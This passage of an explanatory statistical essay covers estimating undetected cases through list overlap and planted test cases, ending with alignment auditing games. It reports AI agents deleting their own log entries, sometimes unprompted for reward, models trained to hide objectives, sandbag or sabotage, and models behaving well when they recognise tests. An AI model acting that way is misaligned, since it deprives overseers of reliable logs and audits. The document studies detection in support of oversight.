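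Whitehead and colleagues also questioned Silverman's identifying assumption that there were no interactions among three lists. They started with a model that allowed these interactions and removed the terms that contributed least, which is as standard a procedure as Silverman's. The estimated total fell to 5,552, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap with the official one. In simulations with three-way interactions and only 648 hidden victims, Silverman's method gave an average estimate of 12,782, and none of its intervals contained the true number. The method could therefore be wrong by a factor of twenty without any warning. The simulations don't show that the real number of hidden victims was small, because the model behind them left that number very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 7 to more than 61,000.

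Vincent, Bales and colleagues defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020), and the critics answered in Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues' *Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (2020). According to the response, the defenders said that richer countries had no reliable method before this one, and that the criticism would disqualify the entire field of statistical modelling. They also thought the simulation should have used a population without the four interactions that Silverman had left out. Whitehead and colleagues replied that a reliable method should work whether or not those interactions exist.

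Supporters of the method improved it by using resampling to allow for the choice of model, which widened the interval to between 9,300 and 14,300. In their own tests on a different example, the old kind of interval contained the true number 61% of the time and the new kind 90%. The change largely answers the objection about choosing interactions but not the one about three-way interactions. Silverman's model fits better by one standard measure, and the model that gives 5,552 fits better by another. Silverman later acknowledged, in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers.

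Binette and Steorts checked such estimates without knowing the true number by treating part of the data as a complete population of known size. For example, the police list in the UK data has 1,169 people. Of these, 68 are also on the charities' list and 81 are on the government list, with 5 on both. The two-list formula gives a total of 1,102, which is close to the truth. If we use the government list as the population instead, the formula gives 405 when the true number is 807. With the charities' list, it gives 340 when the true number is 567. All three results depend on the same five people, so even the two bad ones could be due to chance.

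Such a test also can't show whether the method works for people on no list, because everyone in the test is on at least one list and so could be found. Binette and Steorts agree that the observed data contain no information about the identifying assumption.

The critics were right that the government's range was much too narrow. One defensible model implies about 2,800 hidden victims and another about 8,600, and we can't tell from the lists which is better. In March 2020, the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method, citing problems with the data and the model. Whitehead and colleagues suggested tracking the number of known victims over time instead, while allowing for known changes in detection. That comes close to Quetelet's assumption of a constant detection rate, and it doesn't estimate the total number of victims.

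### Actions missing from an AI agent's logs

With AI agents, researchers can test these estimates against the truth, because they can build a system that records everything. In November 2026, Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents on a test system that kept a complete ledger of their actions. The estimate didn't use this ledger. Two logs recorded the actions as they happened, one on the agents' side and one at the receiving end. A third source was the state of the system afterwards, which showed what the agents had changed or sent, unless a later action had overwritten it. For 15 to 45 seconds midway through each run, Theodoro shut down the relays that carried both logs.

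Each run had about 330 actions, and on average 7% were missing from all three sources. Theodoro combined the two logs into one list, used the final state as the second, and applied the two-list formula. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically off by about four actions. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, such as a laptop going to sleep. Counting those as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300, or 90%. But the faults appear to have had little to do with the missing records, since 20 of the excluded runs had left full records and the interval contained the true number in 19 of those.

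The same runs show how much error shared tools can cause. When Theodoro used only the two logs, whose relays had failed together, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions. Because the logs had lost many of the same actions, they overlapped heavily and looked almost complete.

In four other experiments, Theodoro started with complete logs and removed records from them in various ways.

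| What was wrong with the logs | Share of 95% intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|
| Records lost one at a time, matched by exact identifiers | 95% |
| Records matched by what the action did | 89% in one environment, 40% in another |
| Many actions run through a script that the logs recorded as a single action | 76% |
| Twelve actions in a row lost together | 56% |
| A fifth more records lost for actions that left no trace in the final state | 19% |

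An analyst could not have detected these failures from the estimates alone. When many actions went through a script, the intervals were several times as wide as usual, but noticing this required a comparison without the script. When losses depended on the type of action, mild dependence did the most harm. With a fifth more losses for actions that left no trace, the intervals were barely wider than normal and usually missed the true number. With four fifths more, 91% of the intervals contained the true number, but only because their average width had grown from 39 actions to about 1,900.

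The main experiment had no adversary, since the relays lost records regardless of the action recorded. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and sometimes unprompted when it increased their reward. An agent that deleted only the records of its harmful actions would cause the kind of loss that distorted the estimates most in the table. Theodoro therefore recommends checking the system's design before relying on an estimate. Among other things, at least two logs should record every action individually, with exact identifiers, and one source should differ in kind from the rest.

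### Reporting a range instead of a single total

An analyst who can't justify assuming that the lists are independent can state how much dependence seems possible and report the resulting range of totals. If the odds ratio between the platform's list and the researchers' list is between 1 and 5, there are between 20 and 100 hidden accounts, before allowing for chance.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues do this for Kosovo. They think the two lists probably overlap too much, if anything, so they consider odds ratios above 1.

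| Odds ratio | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| 1.11 | 10,534 | 8,738 to 12,330 |
| 1.25 | 11,588 | 9,568 to 13,607 |
| 1.43 | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |

The odds ratio would have to be about 2 to give 16,941, the total from the original analysis. They consider that strong dependence for these lists. It would be modest for lists of people who differ widely in how well they hide, since the example of skilled and clumsy operators had an odds ratio of 4.7.

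Theodoro tested ranges of this kind on the 277 runs, after seeing the main results. An interval that assumed independence and allowed only for chance contained the true number in 250 runs and was 24 actions wide on average. Allowing odds ratios between 1 and 1.5 raised the count to 271 runs and the average width to 40 actions. Raising the upper limit to 2 widened the interval to 57 actions, but it contained the true number in no more runs. In four of the six runs it still missed, the interval was too high, so an odds ratio below 1 would have been needed. An analyst should therefore include values below 1 unless there is good reason to rule out a division of labour.

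The limits on the odds ratio have to come from outside the lists, for example from records of tips or knowledge of which tools each organisation uses. These limits are still untestable assumptions, but investigators can discuss an odds ratio between two lists. By contrast, Whitehead and colleagues say they do not know how to explain a three-way interaction to anyone but a statistician.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the platform claims that fewer than 50 accounts remain hidden, the odds ratio must be below 2.5 for the claim to be true. The platform must then have found more than 37.5% of the accounts that the researchers missed, compared with 60% of those they found. Someone who knows that both teams use the same software can judge whether that is likely. If nobody can defend an upper limit on the odds ratio, the two lists show only that there are at least 80 accounts.

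## What do planted test cases show about how much is missed?

With overlapping lists, nobody knows how the second list relates to the first. Investigators can avoid part of this problem by making the second list themselves. In seeding, they plant a known number of test cases among the real ones, keep a record of them, and measure the share that searchers catch. This share is a detection rate, d.

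Harlan Mills, a computer scientist, proposed the method in 1972 for estimating how many errors a program contains. A guide to software testing from the US National Bureau of Standards gives the formula:

real errors in total = real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found

Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in a program, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. Then d is 15/20, or 0.75, and the estimated total number of real errors, N, is 30/0.75 = 40, which leaves 10 undetected. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate again, with planted errors in place of marked animals.

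The testers cannot estimate N from the 15 planted errors alone. If they had found 3 real errors, the estimate would be 4, and if they had found 300, it would be 400.

With only 20 planted errors, chance also makes the estimate imprecise. The 95% interval for d runs from about 0.53 to 0.89, which puts N between 34 and 56 before allowing for chance in finding the real errors. If testers found 150 of 200 planted errors, that range would narrow to between 37 and 44.

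Mills also worked out how confident testers can be after finding every planted error. Suppose they find all 99 planted errors and no real ones. If the program contained one real error that was as hard to find as the planted ones, there would be only a 1% chance of this result, because each of the 100 errors would be equally likely to be found last. The testers can then be 99% confident that no real errors remain. With only 9 planted errors, they could be 90% confident.

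All of this assumes that real errors are as likely to be found as planted ones. If they are half as likely to be found, the total in the first example is 80.

| Ease of finding real errors, compared with planted ones | d for real errors | Total N | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as easy | 0.94 | 32 | 2 |
| Equally easy | 0.75 | 40 | 10 |
| Half as easy | 0.375 | 80 | 50 |
| A quarter as easy | 0.19 | 160 | 130 |
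| A tenth as easy | 0.075 | 400 | 370 |

Planting more errors of the same kind would not help anyone choose between these rows.

### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

Software researchers can check whether planted errors are as easy to find as real ones, because some programs come with a record of their real errors. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, 2005) compared a European Space Agency program that had 38 known real errors with seven smaller programs in which engineers had planted errors by hand. On average, 14% of the test cases exposed each real error, but only 3.5% exposed each planted one.

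The engineers tried to make their errors realistic, but the team that assembled the collection discarded 38% of them as too easy to find and 18% as too hard. Planted errors that are too hard make d too low and the estimated total, N, too high. If a search consisted of one random test case, these figures would inflate N fourfold.

Planted errors made by a mechanical rule, such as deleting a statement or swapping a plus for a minus, gave a better estimate of the share of real errors that tests catch. In the space agency's program, sets of 100 tests caught 75% of the mechanical errors and 77% of the real ones. Andrews and colleagues caution that they had real errors for only one program.

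*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* took 17 independently written versions of the same program and made 408 copies, each with one planted error. Both the planted and the real errors varied greatly in how hard they were to find. This variation biases the estimate only if the mix of easy and hard errors differs between the two groups. If half of each group is easy, for example, the average detection rate d is right for both, whereas the same variation would bias an estimate from two overlapping lists. Occasionally, a planted error also corrected a real one.

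Unlike programmers, who don't try to hide their mistakes, spies and propagandists try to hide what they do, so the lower rows of the table are more plausible for them than the top row.

### Fake engagement bought by NATO StratCom

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, has tested social media platforms since 2019 by buying fake activity and checking whether it disappears. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the test run between September and November 2025. The researchers set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and paid commercial suppliers to add comments, likes, shares and views. They traced this engagement to 30,011 fake accounts. They give the cost as €252, although their summary gives that figure for a separate test with advertisements.

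| Platform | Purchased engagement gone after four weeks | Fake accounts gone after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 57% | 82% |
| YouTube | 44% | 55% |
| TikTok | 32% (17% elsewhere in the study) | 4% |
| VKontakte (Russian) | 30% | 96% |
| Facebook | 21% | 39% |
| Instagram | 16% | 22% |
| Bluesky | 0% | 55% |

On average, platforms removed 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. This average weights each platform equally, so it isn't the share of all 30,011 accounts that were removed.

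In the first experiment, in 2019, about four fifths of the purchased engagement on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube was still online after four weeks. The average for the same four platforms rose to 90% in 2020 and was about two thirds in 2025.

VKontakte removed 96% of the accounts but only 30% of their likes and comments. The 30% figure is more relevant to someone concerned with what readers see.

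An unusual strength of these test cases is that they use the same fake accounts that suppliers rent to other customers. The researchers found these accounts also promoting political material, including pages that praised China's military. The removal rates therefore apply directly to influence operations that buy from this market, but probably not to a small team running a few careful personas.

Even for commercial fakes, removal rates only approximate detection rates. The test leaves out accounts that a platform caught before a supplier could sell them. It also misses activity that a platform blocks on arrival. Within three days, suppliers delivered about 77% of what the researchers ordered, compared with 96% the year before, and none of the fake comments ordered for advertisements on TikTok ever appeared. Both omissions make d look too low. But some engagement may have vanished for reasons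 unrelated to detection, such as a supplier recycling its accounts.

At the end, the researchers showed TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts. TikTok removed the fake activity from those posts but left it on the rest. A test in which the platform had been told which posts to check would have given a much higher d.

### AI commenters on Reddit

Another test of detection happened by accident between November 2024 and March 2025, when researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments, some written in the voice of a trauma counsellor or a survivor of sexual assault. Willison's *Unauthorized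 Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the team used dozens of accounts and that people reviewed the comments before posting them.

The forum bans undisclosed AI and has active moderators, but the technology site BGR reported that they learned of the experiment only when the researchers contacted them afterwards. One missed campaign is weak evidence of how much moderators miss, since moderators who caught 80% of such campaigns would still miss one in five. Counting each comment separately gives over a thousand misses, but these are far from independent because they all came from one team using similar methods. Some readers may also have been suspicious without saying so. The episode does show that a campaign of this size can run for four months on a well-moderated forum without the moderators exposing it.

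The Reddit experiment also caused an ethical dispute. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the wider project the year before. The university at first stood by that approval, although it had warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Reddit banned the accounts. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university promised an investigation and the researchers decided not to publish.

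The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using data from the same forum without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. That is a good objection to a persuasion study, but a detection study is harder to run openly because moderators who expect test cases will look for them. The platform's owner can still give permission without telling the moderators, and the planted comments need not include false stories of trauma. The NATO researchers limited the harm by keeping to non-political topics and buying engagement only for their own posts.

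### Insiders added to real computer records

An employer can avoid deceiving anyone by planting cases in a copy of its records. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) tested detectors on the records of about 5,500 people at a company, which contained some 5.5 million actions a day, such as logins, emails and file copies. A separate red team (people who play the attacker) wrote scenarios based on known insider attacks and added the matching actions to real employees' records. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspire to steal the company's intellectual property and start a rival firm.

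In September 2012, the planted activity covered 13 employees and 98 "user-days" (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). The detectors ranked all the user-days in the month by how suspicious they looked. The researchers learned which activity was planted only after they had produced their results.

| Detector | Planted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual combinations of behaviour | 2 | 3 | 72 |
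| Pattern designed for the leader of such a theft | 9 | 43 | 48 |
| Unusual web browsing | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The value of d depends on how many days analysts have time to check. For the first detector, it is 2% if they check 50 days and 73% if they check 5,000. Thousands of ordinary days can rank above a planted one because, as with the polygraph, innocent cases are so much more common. This can happen even though the detector was excellent by the usual academic measure, ranking a randomly chosen planted day above a randomly chosen ordinary one 97% of the time.

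The web-browsing detector did badly because the imaginary thieves hardly used the web. Senator and colleagues warn that such measurements are only as good as the planted cases, and say researchers should repeat the measurements with different cases.

Young, Memory and colleagues, in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, tested detectors over eight months on 27 instances of 13 types of scenario, all planted by a red team. They combined many detectors into one ranking. The chance that a planted day ranked above an ordinary one varied from 72% in November 2012 to 90% the following January. The company and the general method stayed the same, so most of the difference probably came from what the red team had planted.

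Analysts also don't need to find every suspicious day to uncover a plot. In October 2012 the red team planted two conspiracies of three people each. The detector that did best that month ranked a day from one conspiracy 13th and a day from the other 17th, out of about 150,000. An analyst who checked the top 17 would have had a lead on both, but the researchers could tell which detector was best only afterwards.

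Neither study estimated how many real thieves the company employed. Senator and colleagues treated all the genuine records as innocent, reasoning that malicious insiders are rare. A real thief near the top of the ranking would therefore have counted as a false alarm. To estimate the number of real thieves, someone would have had to investigate the highly ranked employees and count the guilty ones.

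The red team also based its scenarios on documented cases, which mostly involve insiders who were caught. If uncaught insiders behave differently, the measured d is probably too high for them.

### Airport checkpoints and staff who know about the test

According to news leaked in 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security carried weapons and fake explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That makes d about 4%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 12%. In one case described by TIME, an alarm sounded, but the officer who searched the investigator missed a fake explosive taped to the investigator's back. Zenko notes in *How Not to Red Team* that the investigators had no specialised training, so a practised smuggler might do better.

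Dividing the number of guns found at airports by 4% would be a mistake, because a gun that its owner has forgotten is in their bag is much easier to spot than a weapon someone has taken care to hide. If screeners at one airport found 30 guns in a year, this formula would give a total of 750. But if most of the owners had forgotten about their guns, the true total would be far smaller.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs most of the screeners, also runs its own tests. Local staff run some, and visiting teams from headquarters repeat the same scenarios as a check. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by the US Congress's auditors, analysed about 15,600 tests from 2017 and early 2018. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught more of the items when local staff ran the test, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. The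 detection rates are classified. For checked baggage, the two sets of results agreed well enough, perhaps because those screeners don't meet the tester.

GAO saw how screeners could tell a test was under way. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint, which was routine there. At another, a screener said officers often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. Zenko adds that some airports had trouble finding testers the screeners didn't know.

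Tip-offs can badly distort d. Suppose screeners normally catch 30% of hidden items, but they recognise the tester in 40% of tests and catch 95% of the items in those tests. The measured rate is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 56%. If they also caught 30 real smugglers, the formula would estimate a total of 54, whereas the true 30% rate would give 100. The TSA had been reporting the local results to the White House budget office as a measure of screener performance.

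About 80 local teams also assembled their own test items, so the same scenario could be easy at one airport and hard at another. The scenarios did not match the threats that worried the agency most. Its 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks through the faster lanes for trusted travellers, but only one of the following year's 30 scenarios used such a lane.

### Frequent tests make searchers more alert

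Planted tests can raise the detection rate even when nobody recognises them as tests, because they make targets more common. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

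A test that fills half the bags with fake weapons would therefore measure a d of about 0.93 for people whose usual d is 0.70. If these people had found 30 real weapons at their usual rate, using the test's d would give an estimate of 2 missed weapons instead of 13.

The bias arises when testers plant cases in a burst and then apply the result to the months before or after, when nothing is planted. It disappears if the planting never stops, because searchers are then equally alert for real and planted cases. Permanent planting may even improve security by keeping targets common. Unlike the searchers in the experiment, airport baggage screeners are trained and work with colleagues, so the size of the effect at an airport could be quite different.

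### Designing test cases

The TSA's headquarters inspectors, whose programme is separate from that of the teams that check local results, avoid several of these problems. They pick airports at random, build every test item centrally and warn the airport's security director only just before starting. They test several checkpoints at once and then leave, because word spreads once one checkpoint knows. They exclude results from officers who have faced the same item before, and they report a confidence interval with each detection rate.

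In Young and colleagues' test, the red team had no detailed knowledge of the detectors, and the people who built the detectors didn't know which scenarios to expect. This stops the builders from tuning a detector to the test. But a real insider might have studied the detector, so a second round in which the red team knows the detector would be worth running.

Most importantly, the planted cases should cover a range of skill levels, and investigators should report d for each. The same applies when researchers train AI models to hide a behaviour and ask auditors to find it. Suppose a platform plants 150 covert accounts, 50 at each of three skill levels, and also finds 33 real ones.

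| Skill | Planted accounts found | d | Real accounts found | Estimated real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 of 50 | 0.9 | 18 | 20 |
| Medium | 25 of 50 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| High | 5 of 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
| Sum of the three levels | | | 33 | 90 |
| All levels pooled | 75 of 150 | 0.5 | 33 | 66 |

The pooled estimate is too low because it assumes that real accounts are spread evenly across the three levels, as the planted ones were. The separate estimates work only if investigators can judge the skill behind each real account they find, and the estimate for highly skilled accounts is imprecise. With 5 of 50 planted accounts found, d could be from about 4% to 21%, so the total for that level could be from 23 to 115. The platform should therefore plant more of its test accounts at the level where it catches fewest. If it planted 500 there and found 50, the range would narrow to 39 to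 65, though chance in how many real accounts it found would still add uncertainty.

If investigators can't judge the opponent's skill, they can use the two extremes to set limits on the total. It is at least 33/0.9, or about 37, if no real account is easier to find than the crudest planted ones, and at most 33/0.1, or 330, if none is harder to find than the most skilful planted ones. The upper limit depends on the red team being at least as good at hiding as any real opponent, and investigators cannot confirm that from the test results.

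## Can audits find deliberately hidden behaviour planted in AI models?

AI developers audit new models for hidden goals and other unwanted behaviour before releasing them. After Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that validating audits is a major challenge, because it is hard to know whether an audit caught everything.

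Auditing games are a form of seeding in which each planted case is a whole model. One team trains a model to have a concealed objective or behaviour, and another team, which isn't told what was planted, tries to find it. The share of attempts that succeed is an estimate of the audit's detection rate, d. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

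### Four teams and one model

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the program that graded its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the aim. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams used several techniques, including a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret.

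Three of the four teams succeeded, which puts the detection rate, d, at 75%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 95%. If the true rate were 40%, at least three of four teams would still succeed 18% of the time. If a developer used the same methods on its real models and found concealed objectives in three of them, the estimated number of models with concealed objectives, N, would be 4 at a detection rate of 75% and 10 at a rate of 30%.

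Adding teams would narrow the interval, but because all the teams examined the same model, the result would still mainly measure how often a team finds this one objective in this one model. The game also provides no estimate of the false-alarm rate, f. Teams were never given a model without a hidden objective, so a team inclined to see hidden objectives everywhere might have done well.

### Games with innocent models

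In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that included some models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. If a model sandbagged on tests of dangerous abilities, its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

The red team supplied five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the models had the missing ability. The other three did not underperform in this way, but two of them had harmless oddities, such as switching languages while reasoning, to test whether the auditors would raise false alarms.

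In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and examine their internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three models that were not underperforming and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two that were. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. They judged two of the five correctly.

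The auditors caught one of the two underperformers in each phase, though not the same one, so the detection rate, d, was 50% in both phases, with an interval from 9% to 91%. The false-alarm rate, f, fell from three out of three in the first phase to two out of three in the second. Because f was higher than d in both phases, a model the auditors flagged was less likely to be an underperformer than one picked at random. Chance could easily explain this, and Taylor and colleagues say their few models and single team of auditors are not enough to estimate a detection rate.

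Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperformers, but it sometimes improved innocent models too. A developer could therefore use such training to learn what a model can do without finding out whether it had been deliberately underperforming. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time for this training, the auditors would probably have caught the other underperformer and cleared another innocent model. They judged this after learning the answers, so it is weaker evidence than the game's results.

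Auditors did much better against models that had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two innocent ones. With so few models, the detection rate d could still be as low as 44% and the false-positive rate f as high as 66%. d is probably lower for saboteurs that try to hide what they are doing.

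### AuditBench

Human auditors are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeds if any guess is right.

AuditBench has 56 models covering 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations, and two learned it from invented documents that described the model as having it. One model in each pair then received milder training against confessing, and the other received stronger training. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

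The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits using ordinary chat alone. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text rather than as a conversation. Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity helped less, and some lowered the success rate. When the agent could push a model's internal activity towards honesty, its success rate fell to 22.3%, because models altered in this way often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

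How much extra access helped also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. In that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If audits had caught 10 real models with hidden behaviour, the first success rate would imply that about 20 existed in total, and the second about 45.

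Results from different games are hard to compare because the planted behaviours differed as well as the access.

| Game | Access | Planted behaviour found | Innocent models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Several techniques, including internal ones | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Transcripts, questions and internal activity | In 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
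| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same, plus training | In 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A person with an automated auditor | In 3 of 3 models, none trained to conceal | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | In 35.5% of audits | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus the best extra tool | In 58.0% of audits | None included |

AuditBench probably overstates how well the auditing agent would do in practice, because the agent gets ten guesses and there is no penalty for wrong ones. A developer with ten suspicions about each new model would have to investigate them all. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so we can't tell how many convincing but false suspicions the agent would raise about a model without one.

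As with the food-ordering agent, the relevant d is that of the whole system. The auditing agent often failed to use a helpful tool it had. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, it never tried it. In other audits, it misread good evidence from a tool. A more capable agent might therefore raise d with the same access.

### Why models from one recipe are not independent

Treating AuditBench's 56 models, or the 896 audits run with each set of tools, as independent tests would make the uncertainty interval far too narrow. Models trained by the same recipe can share whatever makes them easy or hard to audit, and the 16 audits of each model mostly measure how consistent the auditor is.

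Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the ease of discovering a planted behaviour depends on the training method. They trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover each behaviour from the model's internal activity. One of their tools was an "activation oracle", an AI model that describes another model's internal activity in words.

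With this tool, they identified the behaviour on average 41.1% of the time in models they had trained directly and 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by learning from another model's answers. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference. The researchers tested this only with the cake models, but the result suggests that another copy trained the same way would add little information.

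Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all recipes for producing hidden behaviour leave a trace that an audit always finds, and the other half leave none. Then d is 50%. If researchers test 20 models from one recipe, they will catch either all 20 or none. If they catch all 20, they will calculate an interval for d of 84% to 100%, which excludes the true value. If they test 20 models from 20 different recipes, they will catch about 10 and calculate an interval of 30% to 70%.

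Statisticians allow for such grouping by calculating an effective number of independent tests:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If we group AuditBench's models by recipe, n = 56 and m = 14. If ρ were 0.3, the 56 models would give about as much information as 11 independent ones. A success rate of 50% would then have an interval from about 25% to 75%, instead of the 37% to 63% for 56 independent models. If ρ were 1, AuditBench's models would give only as much information as four independent ones, one for each recipe.

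The 14 behaviours also recur across the recipes, and some are much easier to find than others. Using ordinary chat, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits of models with that behaviour, but found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The average d therefore depends on which behaviours the researchers picked.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

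The main argument for planting behaviours is that researchers know the right answer, so they can test which methods work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values planted behaviours because they "give us a testing ground for iteration", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Researchers can also choose behaviours that ordinary training might produce. For example, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' sex, age and race that a medical model could plausibly absorb from its training data.

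If planted behaviours are unrealistically easy to find, a comparison between two audit methods may still be sound, as long as the behaviours are easier for both methods to the same degree. Estimating d for natural behaviours requires a much stronger assumption, that they are as easy to find as planted ones.

Narrow training, in which a model learns from many examples of a single thing, can leave traces that help audits find planted behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted behaviours. They compared each model's internal activity with that of the original model as both read the first few words of unrelated web pages. The difference alone often revealed the subject of the training. An AI investigator with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general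 aim of the training as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

A behaviour that emerged gradually during broad training might leave no such trace, and investigators may have no suitable earlier model for comparison. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Szablewski and colleagues got less consistent results when they mixed in unrelated data. The activation oracle did clearly worse in two of eight comparisons, clearly better in two, and about the same in four.

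Szablewski and colleagues also worked the behaviour into the data from one stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how behaviours develop naturally. The activation oracle identified the behaviour in only 10.8% of attempts on these models. This suggests that estimates of d from the usual planted models are too high for audits that examine internal activity. But the models were small and the behaviours harmless, so the gap may differ in size for a large, deceptive model.

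Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find, because crude training may damage the model. When Wang and colleagues re-examined some of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, they found that one internal tool revealed the behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. They then trained 163 medical models. Those with a racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but those with a sex bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that making planted models more realistic won't always lower d.

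When auditors questioned the medical models in the ordinary way, they did better the more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A model trying to deceive would have a reason to leave the bias out. The auditors also started with ten examples of biased answers, which nobody would have in a real search for an unknown behaviour.

A naturally deceptive model might also hide in ways that nobody thought to plant, which auditing games can't test directly. AuditBench provides some indirect evidence. One of its tools ran a standard set of test scenarios, many about serious sabotage, and gave the auditing agent summaries of the results. Compared with using chat alone, the agent found deference to mistaken users more often with these summaries, but its detection of concern for animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 audits to 37. It had concentrated on the kinds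 of problem the scenarios covered, and a search for behaviour nobody has imagined could go wrong in the same way.

The bias may depend on how the natural behaviour arises. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team built underperformance directly into its models, which may have made it harder to detect than accidental underperformance. A model that reasoned about when to underperform might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could give it away, or harder, if it adapted to the audit. The detection rate d measured in a game could therefore be too low for accidental faults, but is more likely to be too high for a skilled deceiver.

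Software researchers settled a similar question by comparing planted errors with known real ones. AI researchers could do the same by collecting cases of natural misbehaviour discovered by other means, such as user complaints, and having auditors who don't know about them examine the same models. This method would miss misbehaviour that nobody had noticed, but it would show whether planted behaviours are easier to find than similar natural ones.

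### Models that recognise tests

Audits can miss misbehaviour because of evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the audit won't detect its misbehaviour, just as a biologist's traps won't catch an animal that has learned to avoid them. Unlike the animal, the model doesn't need to have met the test before, because an artificial task may be enough to reveal that it is a test.

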